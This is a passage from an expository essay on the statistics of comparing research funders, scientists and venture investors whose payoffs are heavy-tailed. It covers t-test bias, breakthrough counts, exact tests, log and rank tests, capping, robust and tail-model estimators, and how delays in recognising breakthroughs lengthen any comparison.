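| Power law, index 2.5 | 13.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
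| 95% from a narrow bell curve, 5% lognormal | 18.8% | 15.4% | 9.6% |

The last row is the most like research, in that most values are close together and a few are far away. When payoffs are skewed to the right, most of the false alarms are average choosers who haven't yet had an extreme payoff, so their records appear to fall below the benchmark.

The bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the record, doesn't fix this. With the power law and 50 observations, two versions still had false-alarm rates of 10.6% and 8.6%. If a record contains no extreme payoff, resampling it can't produce one. Müller's own test treats the eight largest and eight smallest values separately and assumes that the tails resemble power laws. It lowered the false-alarm rate for the power law to 5.2%, but it needs at least 50 observations and a finite variance. Even with 50 observations, its rate for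 the last kind of data was 12.2%.

Comparing two choosers is safer if their records are equally long. Both records are then equally likely to lack an extreme payoff, so the errors largely cancel. In *Beyond Normality*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated lognormal data with a log-spread of 1, splitting 1,500 observations five to one between two groups with no true difference. A sound test would wrongly favour each group 2.5% of the time. The t-test wrongly favoured the larger group 5.0% of the time and the smaller group 1.2% of the time. The total of 6.2% is close to the expected 5%, so a check of the overall false-alarm rate could easily miss the bias.

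In research, a t-test will therefore tend to favour whoever has the longer record. A committee with hundreds of picks will look better than an equally good scientist with twenty, because the scientist's record is much more likely to lack a big success. Gong and colleagues give a formula for the sample size that keeps the rate of each kind of false alarm within one percentage point of 2.5%. For a five-to-one split, the simpler version of the formula gives a total of about 8,700 observations at a log-spread of 1 and about 39 million at a log-spread of 2.

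Their analysis also implies a bias against bold choosers, even when records are equally long. Suppose two choosers have the same expected payoff, but one backs safer projects and the other backs long shots. The bold chooser's record is more likely to lack the rare payoffs that justify the strategy, so when the t-test wrongly finds that one chooser is worse, that chooser will more often be the bold one.

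Gong and colleagues propose a correction based on the skewness measured in the data. It worked fairly well in their simulation, bringing the two error rates to 3.9% and 2.5%. But the skewness measured from n picks can't be much above √n, and the true skewness at a log-spread of 2 is about 414. Measuring a skewness that high would take about 170,000 picks or more, so the correction would be far too small for most research records.

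Picks that share risks cause a similar problem if they come in groups of very different sizes, such as a funder's large and small programmes. Müller points out that the largest groups then contribute much of the error, which creates a kind of heavy tail even if the individual payoffs have none.

A single great success also counts for little in a t-test. Suppose B has one breakthrough worth X among n picks, and every other payoff on either side is negligible. B's average is X/n, and the estimated standard error of the difference is also X/n. The observed difference is therefore exactly one standard error, but significance takes about two. Doubling X doubles both figures, so the result doesn't change. With k breakthroughs of equal size, the difference is about √k standard errors. If A had none, B would need about four to reach significance, however much each one was worth.

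## Counting breakthroughs instead of averaging payoffs

If a t-test depends mostly on how many breakthroughs a chooser has had, and hardly at all on how large they were, we might as well count them. We record only whether each pick passed the threshold for a breakthrough, then compare the two choosers' hit rates, the fraction of their picks that passed. Every hit counts as one, so no single project can dominate a record. The number of picks needed then depends only on how often each chooser succeeds, even if payoffs have infinite variance.

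### How many breakthroughs a test needs

Suppose two choosers, A and B, make equal numbers of picks and breakthroughs are rare. If B's hit rate is r times A's, each breakthrough is B's with probability r/(1 + r), which is one half if they are equally good. Testing whether B is better is therefore like testing whether a coin is fair, with one toss per breakthrough and none for picks that came to nothing.

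In *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020) use a test of this kind to compare failure rates of machines in Microsoft's cloud. They describe its one-sided version as the most powerful test when failures arrive independently and at a constant rate.

If B is twice as good as A, the number of breakthroughs needed, D, follows in four steps:

- B's expected share of the breakthroughs is 2/3, compared with 1/2 if the choosers are equally good.
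- If they are equally good, B's share typically strays from 1/2 by 0.5/√D. To count as significant, it must stray 1.96 times as far as that.
- If B is twice as good, B's share typically strays from 2/3 by 0.471/√D. For 80% power, 2/3 must lie 0.84 times that distance beyond the line for significance.
- The gap between 2/3 and 1/2 must therefore equal (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.471)/√D, which makes √D about 8.26 and D about 68.

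For any ratio r, the same steps give

**D = ((1.96 × (r + 1) + 1.68 × √r) / (r − 1))²**

| B's hit rate ÷ A's | Breakthroughs needed, both choosers together | With an exact test | Picks per chooser if A's rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 194 | 199 | 7,800 |
| 2 | 68 | 72 | 2,300 |
| 3 | 29 | 30 | 770 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | 280 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 100 |

Medical researchers plan trials the same way when the outcome is an event such as a death. Van Eijk, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2021) explain in *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* that the number of events needed depends on the size of the effect, the split between groups and the error rates, regardless of how long patients are followed. Their example needs 153 events to detect a 37% cut in the death rate, including a small allowance for one early look at the data, while the formula above gives 150. The protocol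 for a lithium trial, *Lithium carbonate in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients homozygous for the C-allele*, requires 72 events to detect a halved rate, with twice as many patients on the drug as on placebo.

*Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events* (Zhang and Hattori, 2026) gives in full a simpler formula that trial planners often use. For equal groups, it is 31.4 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of r. The formula assumes a small difference but works well enough for a doubling, where it gives 65 breakthroughs. For a tenfold difference it gives 6, which is too few, because six breakthroughs are significant only if one chooser gets them all, and a chooser who is ten times as good does that 56% of the time.

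### When to use an exact test

The formula for D assumes that B's share follows a bell curve, which it doesn't when there are few breakthroughs. Under the formula, a lead of four to none counts as significant, as it did in the t-test, but two equally good choosers would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. An exact test adds up the coin-toss probabilities instead, and B needs a lead of six to none to pass it.

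In the earlier example with 20 picks each, five successes to none was just enough. With so few picks, each success noticeably reduced the number left in which to have another. Fisher's exact test accounts for this by counting failures too, so it is the better choice when hit rates are around 10% or more.

Among equally good choosers, the bell-curve test raises a false alarm 6.1% of the time with 29 breakthroughs, 5.7% with 100 and 5.2% with 194. The exact test is clearly better below about 100 breakthroughs, and since any statistics package will run it, there isn't much reason to use the approximation above 100 either. The bell-curve approximation is still useful for planning, because it is never off by more than five breakthroughs in the table.

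In an exact test, the margin needed for significance changes only by whole breakthroughs, so an extra breakthrough can lower the power. If B is three times as good, 30 breakthroughs give 80% power and 31 give 77%.

### From breakthroughs to picks

If A finds breakthroughs in 1% of picks and B in 2%, one pick by each produces 0.03 breakthroughs on average. Collecting 68 therefore takes 68/0.03, or about 2,270 picks per chooser. We can check this with the standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

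**n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²**

With rates of 1% and 2%, the two terms inside the large bracket are 0.337 and 0.145. Squaring their sum gives 0.232, and dividing that by 0.01² gives about 2,300 picks for each chooser.

The number of picks needed depends heavily on the base rate (A's hit rate). To detect a doubling, each chooser needs about 200 picks if the base rate is 10%, 2,300 if it is 1% and 23,500 if it is 0.1%. The expected number of breakthroughs, counting both choosers, barely changes, at about 60, 70 and 71. A committee that makes 100 picks a year would take 2, 23 or 235 years, plus follow-up. A scientist who starts two projects a year would need a century even at a base rate of 10%.

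Since nobody knows the base rate precisely, it may be better to set a target number of breakthroughs than a target number of picks. Trials that run until a set number of events has occurred keep their statistical power even if the planners misjudged how common the events would be. The drawback, as van Eijk and colleagues point out, is that nobody knows beforehand how long the trial will last.

Venture capital provides some real hit rates. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) counts a start-up as a success if it raised more than $500 million, or was sold or listed on a stock market at a value above that. Companies count as failures if, within eight years of founding, they had not been sold or listed and had not raised substantial further funding. On this measure, 1.9% of all start-ups succeeded, compared with 3.2% of those backed by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up programme,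 and 5.6% of those backed by leading venture firms. According to *GPTree* (2024), the figures come from more than 115,000 American companies founded between 2014 and 2016, and the leading firms are a group of nine.

At these rates, it would take about 1,150 picks each to show that a leading firm does better than Y Combinator, and about 2,300 each to show that Y Combinator does better than a random investor. Testing one chooser against a known benchmark takes far fewer picks. A firm with a true rate of 5.6% would need about 200 to show that it beats a fixed 1.9%.

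More breakthroughs are also needed when picks share risks, for example when one good idea leads to several breakthroughs. Zhang and Hattori describe a correction for trials in which the same patient can have several events. It multiplies the number of events needed by an inflation factor, which under their simplest assumptions is the variance of the number of events per patient divided by its mean. For a chooser, each line of work corresponds to a patient. If breakthroughs always came in threes, detecting a doubling would take about 200 breakthroughs instead of 68.

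### Where to set the threshold

A high threshold keeps the count close to the rare projects that matter most, but leaves fewer projects to count. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2018), in *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs*, write that in most countries and institutions, publications reporting real progress appear less than once a year. Two institutions that each produced one a year would take 34 years to reach a combined 68. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito also object that the usual alternative, counting papers among the most cited few per cent, uses a threshold that is arbitrary and too low.

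Suppose payoffs are lognormal with a log-spread of 2, and B doubles every payoff that A would have got. The table shows the results for three thresholds.

| Threshold | A's hit rate | B's hit rate | Share of A's total value above it | Picks per chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of A's payoffs | 10% | 17.5% | 76% | 330 |
| Top hundredth | 1% | 2.4% | 37% | 1,400 |
| Top thousandth | 0.1% | 0.3% | 14% | 7,600 |

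Raising the threshold makes B's advantage look bigger, but it also leaves fewer breakthroughs to count, which outweighs the bigger advantage. At the lowest threshold, counting breakthroughs takes less than a sixth of the 2,100 picks that the formula gave for comparing average payoffs, and about half of the 700 from the rougher calculation that allowed for how t-tests behave.

A low threshold helps only if better choosers also make better ordinary picks. Suppose B finds breakthroughs in 2% of picks and A in 1%, but both find merely good projects in another 9%. A test that counts only breakthroughs needs about 2,300 picks from each chooser. If the threshold also lets in the good projects, the hit rates are 11% and 10%, and the test needs about 14,800 picks from each.

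Some evidence supports using a low threshold for research. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues, 2012) scored 500 universities by the share of their papers among the most cited 10% in their field and year. Moving the threshold to 5% or 20% hardly mattered, with correlations of 0.99 between the scores. But each university had thousands of papers, and a threshold of 5% is still far below a breakthrough. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito estimate an institution's chance of a breakthrough from the citations of its ordinary papers. This works if breakthroughs are the far end of the same lognormal distribution. They think this is probably true, but they warn against using citations to assess individual researchers or small groups.

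A reasonable compromise is to use the highest threshold that still yields enough breakthroughs for the test. The threshold can be relative, such as the top 1% of papers from the same field and year, so that older papers don't have an advantage just because they have had longer to collect citations.

Whoever sets the threshold must do so before seeing the results. Suppose two equally good choosers have long records, and someone who favours neither ranks all their projects by payoff, then looks for a threshold that separates the two choosers. If they can try any threshold that counts between 6 and 30 projects as breakthroughs, they will find a "significant" difference about 13% of the time, even with an exact test at each threshold. Someone with a favourite could pick such a threshold without meaning to cheat, by deciding that the favourite's fourth-best project was obviously a breakthrough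 and the rival's best one wasn't.

### The objection that counts ignore size

Waltman and colleagues also found that the University of Göttingen ranked 2nd of the 500 universities by average citations, after adjusting for field and year, but 238th by its share of highly cited papers. Nearly all of the difference came from a single paper, cited more than 16,000 times in under three years. Without it, Göttingen would have ranked 219th by average citations. Waltman and colleagues prefer the count for this reason, and that seems right for judging a whole university. But if the aim is to find whoever produces papers like that one, using the count discards the most important observation in the data.

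Counting breakthroughs can miss a difference of any size between two choosers. Suppose both have a hit rate of 2%, but one's breakthroughs are worth $10 million each and the other's $100 million. If breakthroughs account for nearly all the value, the second chooser is about ten times as good, but the counts won't show this however long the records are.

Taleb (2019) makes a similar argument about forecasting in general in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. Success at yes-or-no questions approaches a bell curve quickly whatever the underlying distribution, while success measured in payoffs can need a far larger sample to do so. Taleb concludes that a good record on yes-or-no questions may be weak evidence of good payoffs, and can even be a sign of worse ones. In venture capital, for example, a riskier project is less likely to succeed but pays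 more if it does.

Which chooser a hit count wrongly favors can depend on the threshold for a hit. Suppose two choosers have the same expected payoff, but the log-spread of payoffs is 1 for a cautious chooser and 2 for a bold one. If a hit means beating the average payoff, the cautious chooser hits 31% of the time and the bold one 16%. If a hit means ten times the average, the cautious chooser hits 0.25% of the time and the bold one 1.6%. With a long enough record, the cautious chooser would have a highly significant lead at the first threshold and the bold one at the second, although neither is the better chooser.

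Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) put the objection more strongly in *The Probability Conflation*, writing that being good at predicting the chance of passing a threshold "provides no information" on the expected payoff beyond it. That goes too far for comparing choosers. Under Taleb's own formula for power laws, the average payoff among hits is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, or about 7 times when the index α is 1.16. If two choosers' payoffs have the same index above the threshold, their hits are equally valuable on average, and a chooser with twice the hit rate gets twice the value from breakthroughs. The count of hits is then a much less noisy measure of that value. More generally, the count is informative as long as skill raises the hit rate without making the hits less valuable.

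This condition is hard to check. Suppose A's hit rate is 1% with an index of 1.16, and B's is 1.5% with an index of 1.3. B finds 50% more breakthroughs, but their total value is about 10% lower. Telling those two indices apart would take around 1,200 breakthroughs from each chooser, even with the most efficient estimator. The venture capital figures can't be used to check the condition, because a company worth $600 million and one worth $60 billion each count as one success.

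Skill at picking fairly common successes may not extend to rare ones. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend forecasting tournaments against Taleb's criticism and report lasting differences in skill between forecasters. Their programme's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and control groups on more than 400 questions over four years. But the organisers had chosen questions with probabilities between about 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the gains from their methods should fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how rare events must be before the gains disappear. That seems a good reason to be wary of a chooser who has shown an advantage only at a low threshold.

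### Scoring rate and size together

An obvious fix is to multiply the hit rate by the average value of a hit, which gives the breakthrough value per pick. This score would separate the choosers whose breakthroughs differ tenfold in value. It needs more data than the hit rate alone, because the average value has its own sampling error.

Insurers face the same problem with claims. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook, sets separate standards for how much data an insurer needs to trust the number of claims, their average size and the total loss. If claims arrive independently, an insurer needs about 1,540 expected claims to be 95% sure that the number of claims is within 5% of its expected value. For the average size, *The Credibility Theory applied to backtesting Counterparty Credit Risk* (2014) multiplies that 1,540 by the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation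 of claim sizes divided by their mean. For the total loss, the multiplier is one plus that square.

The last multiplier also applies roughly to the two-part score. With lognormal payoffs, a log-spread of 2 and a threshold at the top 1%, the squared coefficient of variation among hits is about 2.8. Detecting a doubled hit rate would then take about 260 breakthroughs instead of 68, if the better chooser's hits are no larger than the other's. But if hit rates are equal and one chooser's hits are ten times as large, about 27 breakthroughs from each would be enough to detect the difference in average size, which can't be detected by counting.

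It is therefore worth reporting the hit rate and the average size of a hit separately, as well as their product, so that noise in the sizes doesn't hide a clear lead in hit rate. If payoffs above the threshold follow a power law with an index of 2 or below, the coefficient of variation is infinite and these multipliers can't be used. The average size of a hit is then as hard to estimate as the average payoff was, and the hit rate is the only part of the score that can be estimated well from a record of realistic length.

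## Logarithms, ranks and trimmed averages

Several methods fall between counting breakthroughs and averaging payoffs. They use the sizes of payoffs, or at least their order, but limit how much one project can change the result. They can therefore need far fewer picks. But most of them don't measure the expected payoff, and some can rank the worse chooser higher.

### Comparing logarithms

The simplest method is to take the logarithm of every payoff and run an ordinary t-test on the logarithms. If payoffs are lognormal, their logarithms follow a bell curve, so the standard formula works well. Doubling every payoff adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to each logarithm and leaves the log-spread σ unchanged, which gives

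**n = 15.7 × (σ/0.69)² = 32.7 × σ²**

| Log-spread | Picks per chooser, comparing logarithms | Picks per chooser, comparing plain averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 67 |
| 2 | 131 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 294 | 318,000 |

The last column is probably too high, but even the rougher estimates, 700 picks at a log-spread of 2 and 20,000 at 3, are about 5 and 70 times the numbers for logarithms. With logarithms and a log-spread of 2, a committee that makes 100 picks a year would need about 16 months, but a scientist who starts two projects a year would still need 65 years.

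Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, simulated experiments with 20 observations per group, a log-spread of about 1.4 and a true threefold difference between groups. The t-test detected the difference 69% of the time using logarithms and 35% using the raw values.

Comparing the logarithms of payoffs works even when the payoffs have infinite variance. If payoffs follow a pure power law with tail index α, the standard deviation of their logarithms is 1/α. At an index of 1.16, detecting that one chooser's payoffs are typically twice another's takes about 24 picks per chooser, compared with roughly 26 million using plain averages. Real payoffs probably vary more at the low end than a pure power law allows, so 24 is likely too low.

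The average logarithm, converted back into a payoff, is the geometric mean. For lognormal payoffs this equals the median, so the test compares the choosers' median payoffs.

Projects that yield nothing are a more practical problem, since zero has no logarithm. A common fix is to add a small constant to every payoff, but the result then depends on the constant. Suppose half of each chooser's projects yield nothing, the rest are lognormal with a log-spread of 2, and B's payoffs are double A's. If we add a hundredth of A's median success to each payoff, the test needs about 1,100 picks per chooser. If we add a ten-thousandth, it needs about 3,200, because the gap between failures and successes is then much larger than the differences among successes. Comparing the success rates separately and taking logarithms of the successes alone is better, and needs about 260 picks per chooser.

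### Comparing ranks

The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, ranks both choosers' payoffs in one list and compares each chooser's average rank. This amounts to estimating how often a random pick of B's would beat a random pick of A's. The null hypothesis is that B wins half of these pairings.

If payoffs are lognormal with equal log-spreads, the rank test needs only about 5% more picks than the test on logarithms, or 137 at a log-spread of 2. It gives the same answer whether or not we take logarithms first, and we don't need to know the shape of the distribution. Zeros count as ties, but too many ties increase the number of picks needed. In the example where half the projects fail, a rank test on all the picks would need about 1,950 per chooser.

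The rank test doesn't estimate how much better one chooser is on average. For this reason, *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) warns against automatically using it in place of a t-test. A chooser who wins 60% of pairings might have an expected payoff twice as high as the other chooser's, ten times as high, or lower.

The signed-rank test, a related test for paired data such as two choosers' picks matched by year, is a valid test of the average difference only if the differences are symmetric. That is a strong assumption when one chooser takes bigger risks than the other. Rank tests still have a reputation for being safe because they make few assumptions. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026), which mainly criticizes the signed-rank test, reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that 18 describe such "non-parametric" methods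 as making no assumptions of this kind.

### The bold chooser

Suppose A is cautious, with a median payoff of 1 and a log-spread of 1, and B is bold, with a median of 0.61 and a log-spread of 2. A's expected payoff is 1.65 and B's is 4.48, about 2.7 times as much.

With 157 picks each, the test on logarithms has an 80% chance of wrongly finding A significantly better. B wins only 41% of pairings, so the rank test makes the same mistake about three-quarters of the time. More data would make both mistakes more likely. The plain average is noisy, but it would put B ahead in well over nine out of ten such records.

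Both tests correctly show that A's typical pick is better. But half of B's value comes from payoffs of 33 or more, and B would have only about four of those in 157 picks. Taking logarithms or ranks shrinks their influence so much that the other 153 picks outweigh them. This is a serious failure for someone who wants the most total value, and it is quite likely in research, where people differ a lot in how much risk they take.

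Even small differences in spread can mislead a rank test. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, simulated pairs of skewed distributions with the same mean and median but standard deviations 10% apart. With 1,000 observations per group, the rank test was significant 28% of the time for one lognormal pair and 99% of the time for a pair from another skewed family. The t-test was significant about 5% of the time, as it should be. Fagerland recommends t-tests for large studies even when data are heavily skewed, but that advice doesn't carry over to a log-spread of 2 or 3, because the most skewed lognormal in the simulations had a log-spread of only about 0.83.

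Welch's t-test on logarithms and the Brunner–Munzel test on ranks are versions of the two tests that allow for unequal spreads. Motulsky and colleagues recommend them because they keep the false alarm rate close to 5%. The tests don't help with the bold chooser, since they still compare typical payoffs or pairings.

Logarithms and ranks are safe if the better chooser multiplies all payoffs by about the same factor, which on a logarithmic scale is a shift. For lognormal payoffs, this means that the two log-spreads must be equal. If they aren't,

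**ratio of expected payoffs = ratio of medians × exp((σ_B² − σ_A²)/2)**

A small increase in boldness can double the expected payoff without changing the median, as happens when the log-spread rises from 2 to 2.32.

To check whether two choosers differ only by a shift, we can sort each one's payoffs and plot the logarithms of one list against those of the other. If they do, the points fall along a line parallel to the diagonal. If B is bolder and is on the vertical axis, the line is steeper. We can also test whether the log-spreads differ. Fewer than 20 picks each would usually be enough to tell a log-spread of 1 from one of 2, but telling 2 from 2.32 takes about 355 picks each. With the 131 picks that are enough to compare medians, we would detect that smaller difference only about 40% of the time, so failing to find it is weak evidence that the choosers are equally bold.

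Counting large payoffs is another check. In the example, B would typically get about 12 payoffs above 10 in 157 picks, and A would get about 2. If one chooser leads on logarithms and the other clearly leads on large payoffs, they probably differ in boldness.

None of these checks works well if two choosers differ only in their most extreme payoffs. Suppose A's and B's payoffs both start with a log-spread of 2, but the top 1% of B's are then made ten times as large. B's expected payoff is now more than four times A's. Yet in 131 picks B would get only about 1.3 of these larger payoffs on average, and 27% of the time B would get none and have a record that looks just like A's.

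### Capping and trimming

A less drastic option keeps payoffs on their original scale but limits the largest ones. Capping, also called winsorizing, replaces every payoff above some limit with that limit. Trimming removes the most extreme payoffs.

The table shows what capping does if B doubles every payoff and the log-spread is 2.

| Cap | Picks per chooser | B's expected payoff after capping ÷ A's |
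|---|---|---|
| Start of A's top tenth | 180 | 1.4 |
| Start of A's top hundredth | 300 | 1.7 |
| Start of A's top thousandth | 550 | 1.9 |
| None | 2,100 | 2.0 |

A lower cap makes the difference easier to detect but understates it more. The understatement hardly matters if the aim is to find the better chooser, since all the caps put B ahead. It matters more with the bold chooser, because A comes out ahead unless the cap is above about five times A's median. Even a cap of ten times A's median shrinks B's advantage from 172% to 28%.

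Online retailers have tested capping on customers' spending, which is also heavy-tailed. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (Wang and Burke, 2019) found a tail index between 1 and 2 in eBay's data. In its simulated experiments, with 5 million customers and a true increase of 1% in average spending, plain averages typically missed the true increase by about 7 percentage points. Capped averages varied far less, but understated the 1% increase by about 0.4 percentage points on average.

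Wang and Burke also found that both groups must have the same cap. They simulated 500 comparisons with no true difference and counted how many were significant at the 10% level, where one would expect about 50. When they capped each group at its own 99th percentile, 79 were significant, compared with 46 when they used a single cap from the combined data. Two choosers should therefore share a cap, preferably one fixed before anyone sees the payoffs. The best cap rises with the amount of data and the size of the true effect, so no single percentile suits every comparison.

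In *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data*, Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues examined 699 randomised trials in Amazon's supply chain. The true effect in a real trial is unknown, so they split each trial in two and compared estimates from one part with the plain difference in averages from the other, a noisy but unbiased benchmark. Across the trials, methods that strongly reduced the influence of large values came closer to the benchmark, despite their bias.

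This is good evidence for capping when differences are small and affect most of the distribution, but weaker evidence for capping when comparing choosers, who may differ mainly in their extreme payoffs.

### Robust estimates of the average

The median of means (the median of block averages described earlier) and Catoni's estimator limit the influence of extreme payoffs while still estimating the expected payoff. In a plain average, each payoff pulls the estimate toward itself in proportion to its distance, and the average is the point where the pulls from above and below cancel. Catoni's estimator makes the pull of distant payoffs grow only logarithmically, so a payoff 100 units above the estimate, on the scale the method uses, pulls with a force of about 8.5 instead of 100.

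*Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (Van Parys and Zwart, 2026) sets out the guarantees. Let s be the standard deviation of payoffs, n the number of picks, β the accepted chance that the error in one direction is too large, and L the natural logarithm of 1/β.

- Catoni's estimator stays within s × √(2L/(n − 2L)) of the true mean, but one must know s, or an upper limit on it, in advance.
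- The median of means stays within s × √(32L/n), using about 8L blocks, and doesn't require knowing s.

For the usual 2.5% in each direction, L is 3.7 and the median of means uses 30 blocks. At a log-spread of 2, guaranteeing an estimate within 50% of the true mean takes about 1,600 picks with Catoni's estimator and 25,000 with the median of means. These are worst-case numbers, and both methods often do better. But robust estimators mainly protect against occasional huge errors, and their guaranteed error is still proportional to the standard deviation, which is why plain averages needed so many picks.

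They can also fail badly on short records. Suppose again that A finds breakthroughs in 1% of picks and B in 2%, and that everything else is worth nothing. The median of 30 block averages is zero unless about half the blocks contain a breakthrough. A block of A's picks needs at least 69 picks to have a better than even chance of containing one, so A needs about 2,070 picks in all. B needs about 1,050. On records shorter than that, the estimate for both choosers will usually be zero.

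Robust estimators don't solve the problem, described earlier, of records that contain no extreme payoff. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) shows this with two distributions that are identical except for one rare value. In its example with 200 observations, the rare value makes up about 1.5% of the population, so a sample contains three on average. About 5% of samples contain none, and those samples look the same under both distributions, although the means differ. Discarding the rare values, which may look like errors, changes the quantity being estimated.

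Hammouda and colleagues measure the problem with an "effective sample size", which is small when rare, very large values account for most of the variance. By their definition, at 95% confidence and a log-spread of 2, the effective size is about 460 for a record of 2,100 picks and about 4 for a record of 131. They also prove that the effective size can't be determined from the data alone, so one has to assume a lower limit for the effective size to get a valid interval for the mean.

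Checking records as they grow requires a similar assumption. A committee that compares two choosers every year, and stops as soon as one is significantly ahead, will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval for each length of record, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true mean. Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, built such sequences for heavy-tailed data, and in their simulations the intervals were only slightly wider than Catoni's ordinary ones. The method also works when the variance is infinite, with intervals that narrow more slowly, as they do for any average of such payoffs. But the user must supply an upper limit on the variance, or on a similar measure of spread if the variance is infinite. For research payoffs, that limit would be largely a guess.

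### Modelling the tail

Since some assumption about unseen payoffs is unavoidable, we could state one openly and use it to estimate the expected payoff. The simplest is that payoffs are lognormal all the way up. The logarithm of the expected payoff is then the average logarithm plus σ²/2, and we can estimate both parts from all the picks. Allowing for the error in both, detecting a doubling takes

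**n = 32.7 × (σ² + σ⁴/2)**

This gives about 49, 390 and 1,620 picks per chooser at log-spreads of 1, 2 and 3, more than the test on logarithms requires but far fewer than plain averages do. It also ranks the bold chooser correctly, and about 106 picks each give an 80% chance of finding B significantly better.

The method's weakness is that it extrapolates from ordinary picks to rare, large payoffs. At a log-spread of 2, about a fifth of the expected payoff comes from the top 1 in 400 picks, and a record of 390 picks contains about one such pick. The ordinary picks won't show whether the real tail is heavier or lighter than a lognormal's.

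Semiparametric methods make an assumption only about the tail. Taddy, Lopes and Gardner (2016), in *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions*, developed one for eBay experiments on hundreds of millions of users. It works in three steps:

- Choose a high threshold, and use the observed payoffs below it without assuming any particular shape.
- Fit a power-law-like curve to the payoffs above it, combining the data with prior beliefs about how heavy the tail is.
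- Add the two parts together, weighted by how often payoffs fall on each side of the threshold.

Data on hundreds of millions of users contain plenty of extreme values to fit, but a chooser might have only 20. If the fitted index is 1.5, its 95% range with 20 payoffs above the threshold is about 0.8 to 2.2, even with the most efficient estimator. At the top of that range, the average payoff above the threshold is about 1.9 times the threshold, and at the bottom it is infinite. The estimated average would therefore depend mostly on the prior beliefs. Reducing the standard error of the index to 0.1 would take about 225 payoffs above the threshold, or 22,500 picks if the threshold is at the top hundredth.

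We could instead learn the tail's shape from other choosers. *Semiparametric Exponential Families for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2013) combines a small sample with a large background sample in this way. On simulated data and data from Facebook, its estimates of the mean were considerably better than those from capping or fitting a tail to the small sample alone. A funder could pool thousands of past projects to estimate the tail, and use each chooser's own record to estimate how often that chooser's picks reach it.

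Using a shared tail seems the most promising option for records of a few hundred picks, as long as the choosers work in similar fields and take similar risks. But if B's extreme successes are larger than everyone else's, the shared tail will pull the estimate of their size towards the average, and B may have too few of them to correct it.

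## How many years of follow-up a test needs

All the methods so far assume we already know what each pick was worth. In practice, a test has to wait for the choosers to make enough picks, for someone to carry out the projects, and for other people to recognize which ones were breakthroughs. A bigger budget shortens the first wait because it pays for more picks a year. The other two waits make up the follow-up, and a bigger budget shortens them much less.

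### Adding the delay

Suppose both choosers make picks at a steady rate, and the delay between picking a breakthrough and its recognition is exponential with an average of L years. The chance that recognition comes within t years is then 1 − exp(−t/L). By year T, breakthroughs from the first year have had nearly T years to gain recognition, and those from last month have had almost none. Adding up the chances over all the picks gives

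**breakthroughs recognized by year T = yearly rate × (T − L × (1 − exp(−T/L)))**

The yearly rate is the number of eventual breakthroughs the two choosers pick each year. The term after the minus sign is the backlog of breakthroughs that nobody has recognized yet, which grows until it equals L years' worth.

In the running example, 1% of A's picks and 2% of B's are breakthroughs, and a test needs 68 breakthroughs from the two combined. If each makes 50 picks a year, together they pick 1.5 breakthroughs a year. The table shows how many years the test takes, using illustrative delays.

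| Picks a year per chooser | No delay | Average delay of 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| 100 | 23 | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The delay adds about L years to the test for choosers who make few picks. This hardly matters for a scientist who starts two projects a year, because the test would take over a thousand years anyway. For choosers who make thousands of picks, the delay accounts for most of the time. For them, the time shrinks only with the square root of the number of picks, so ten times as many picks make the test about three times as fast.

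The fastest tests also use only a small part of the evidence. With 5,000 picks a year and an average delay of five years, the two choosers have picked about 340 breakthroughs when the test ends, but only a fifth of these have been recognized.

Assuming an exponential delay makes the follow-up look too short, because it lets some breakthroughs appear almost at once. With an average delay of five years, 18% appear within a year of the pick, but few real projects are that quick. A fixed minimum delay adds its full length to every figure in the table, so a three-year minimum raises 2.3 years to 5.3. Even if the average delay stays at five years, with a fixed three years followed by an exponential delay averaging two, the test takes 4.5 years instead of 2.3.

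A funder who wants a faster result could have each chooser make all their picks at the start. About 2,270 picks each would produce the 68 breakthroughs, but the funder would have to wait for the last one. With twice as many picks, the funder would have to wait for only half the breakthroughs, which takes about 3.5 years if the average delay is five years.

### Reading the results too early

Comparing choosers on their results so far is unfair to a chooser whose projects mature late, though it avoids a long wait.

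Suppose B still finds twice as many breakthroughs as A, but B's take 20 years on average to gain recognition and A's take five. In the first few years, A's recognized breakthroughs outnumber B's by almost two to one. If both make picks at the same steady rate, B takes about 21 years to catch up. With 5,000 picks a year each, we would expect 92 recognized breakthroughs from A and 58 from B after five years. A test at that point has about an 80% chance of wrongly finding A significantly better, and more picks would raise that chance.

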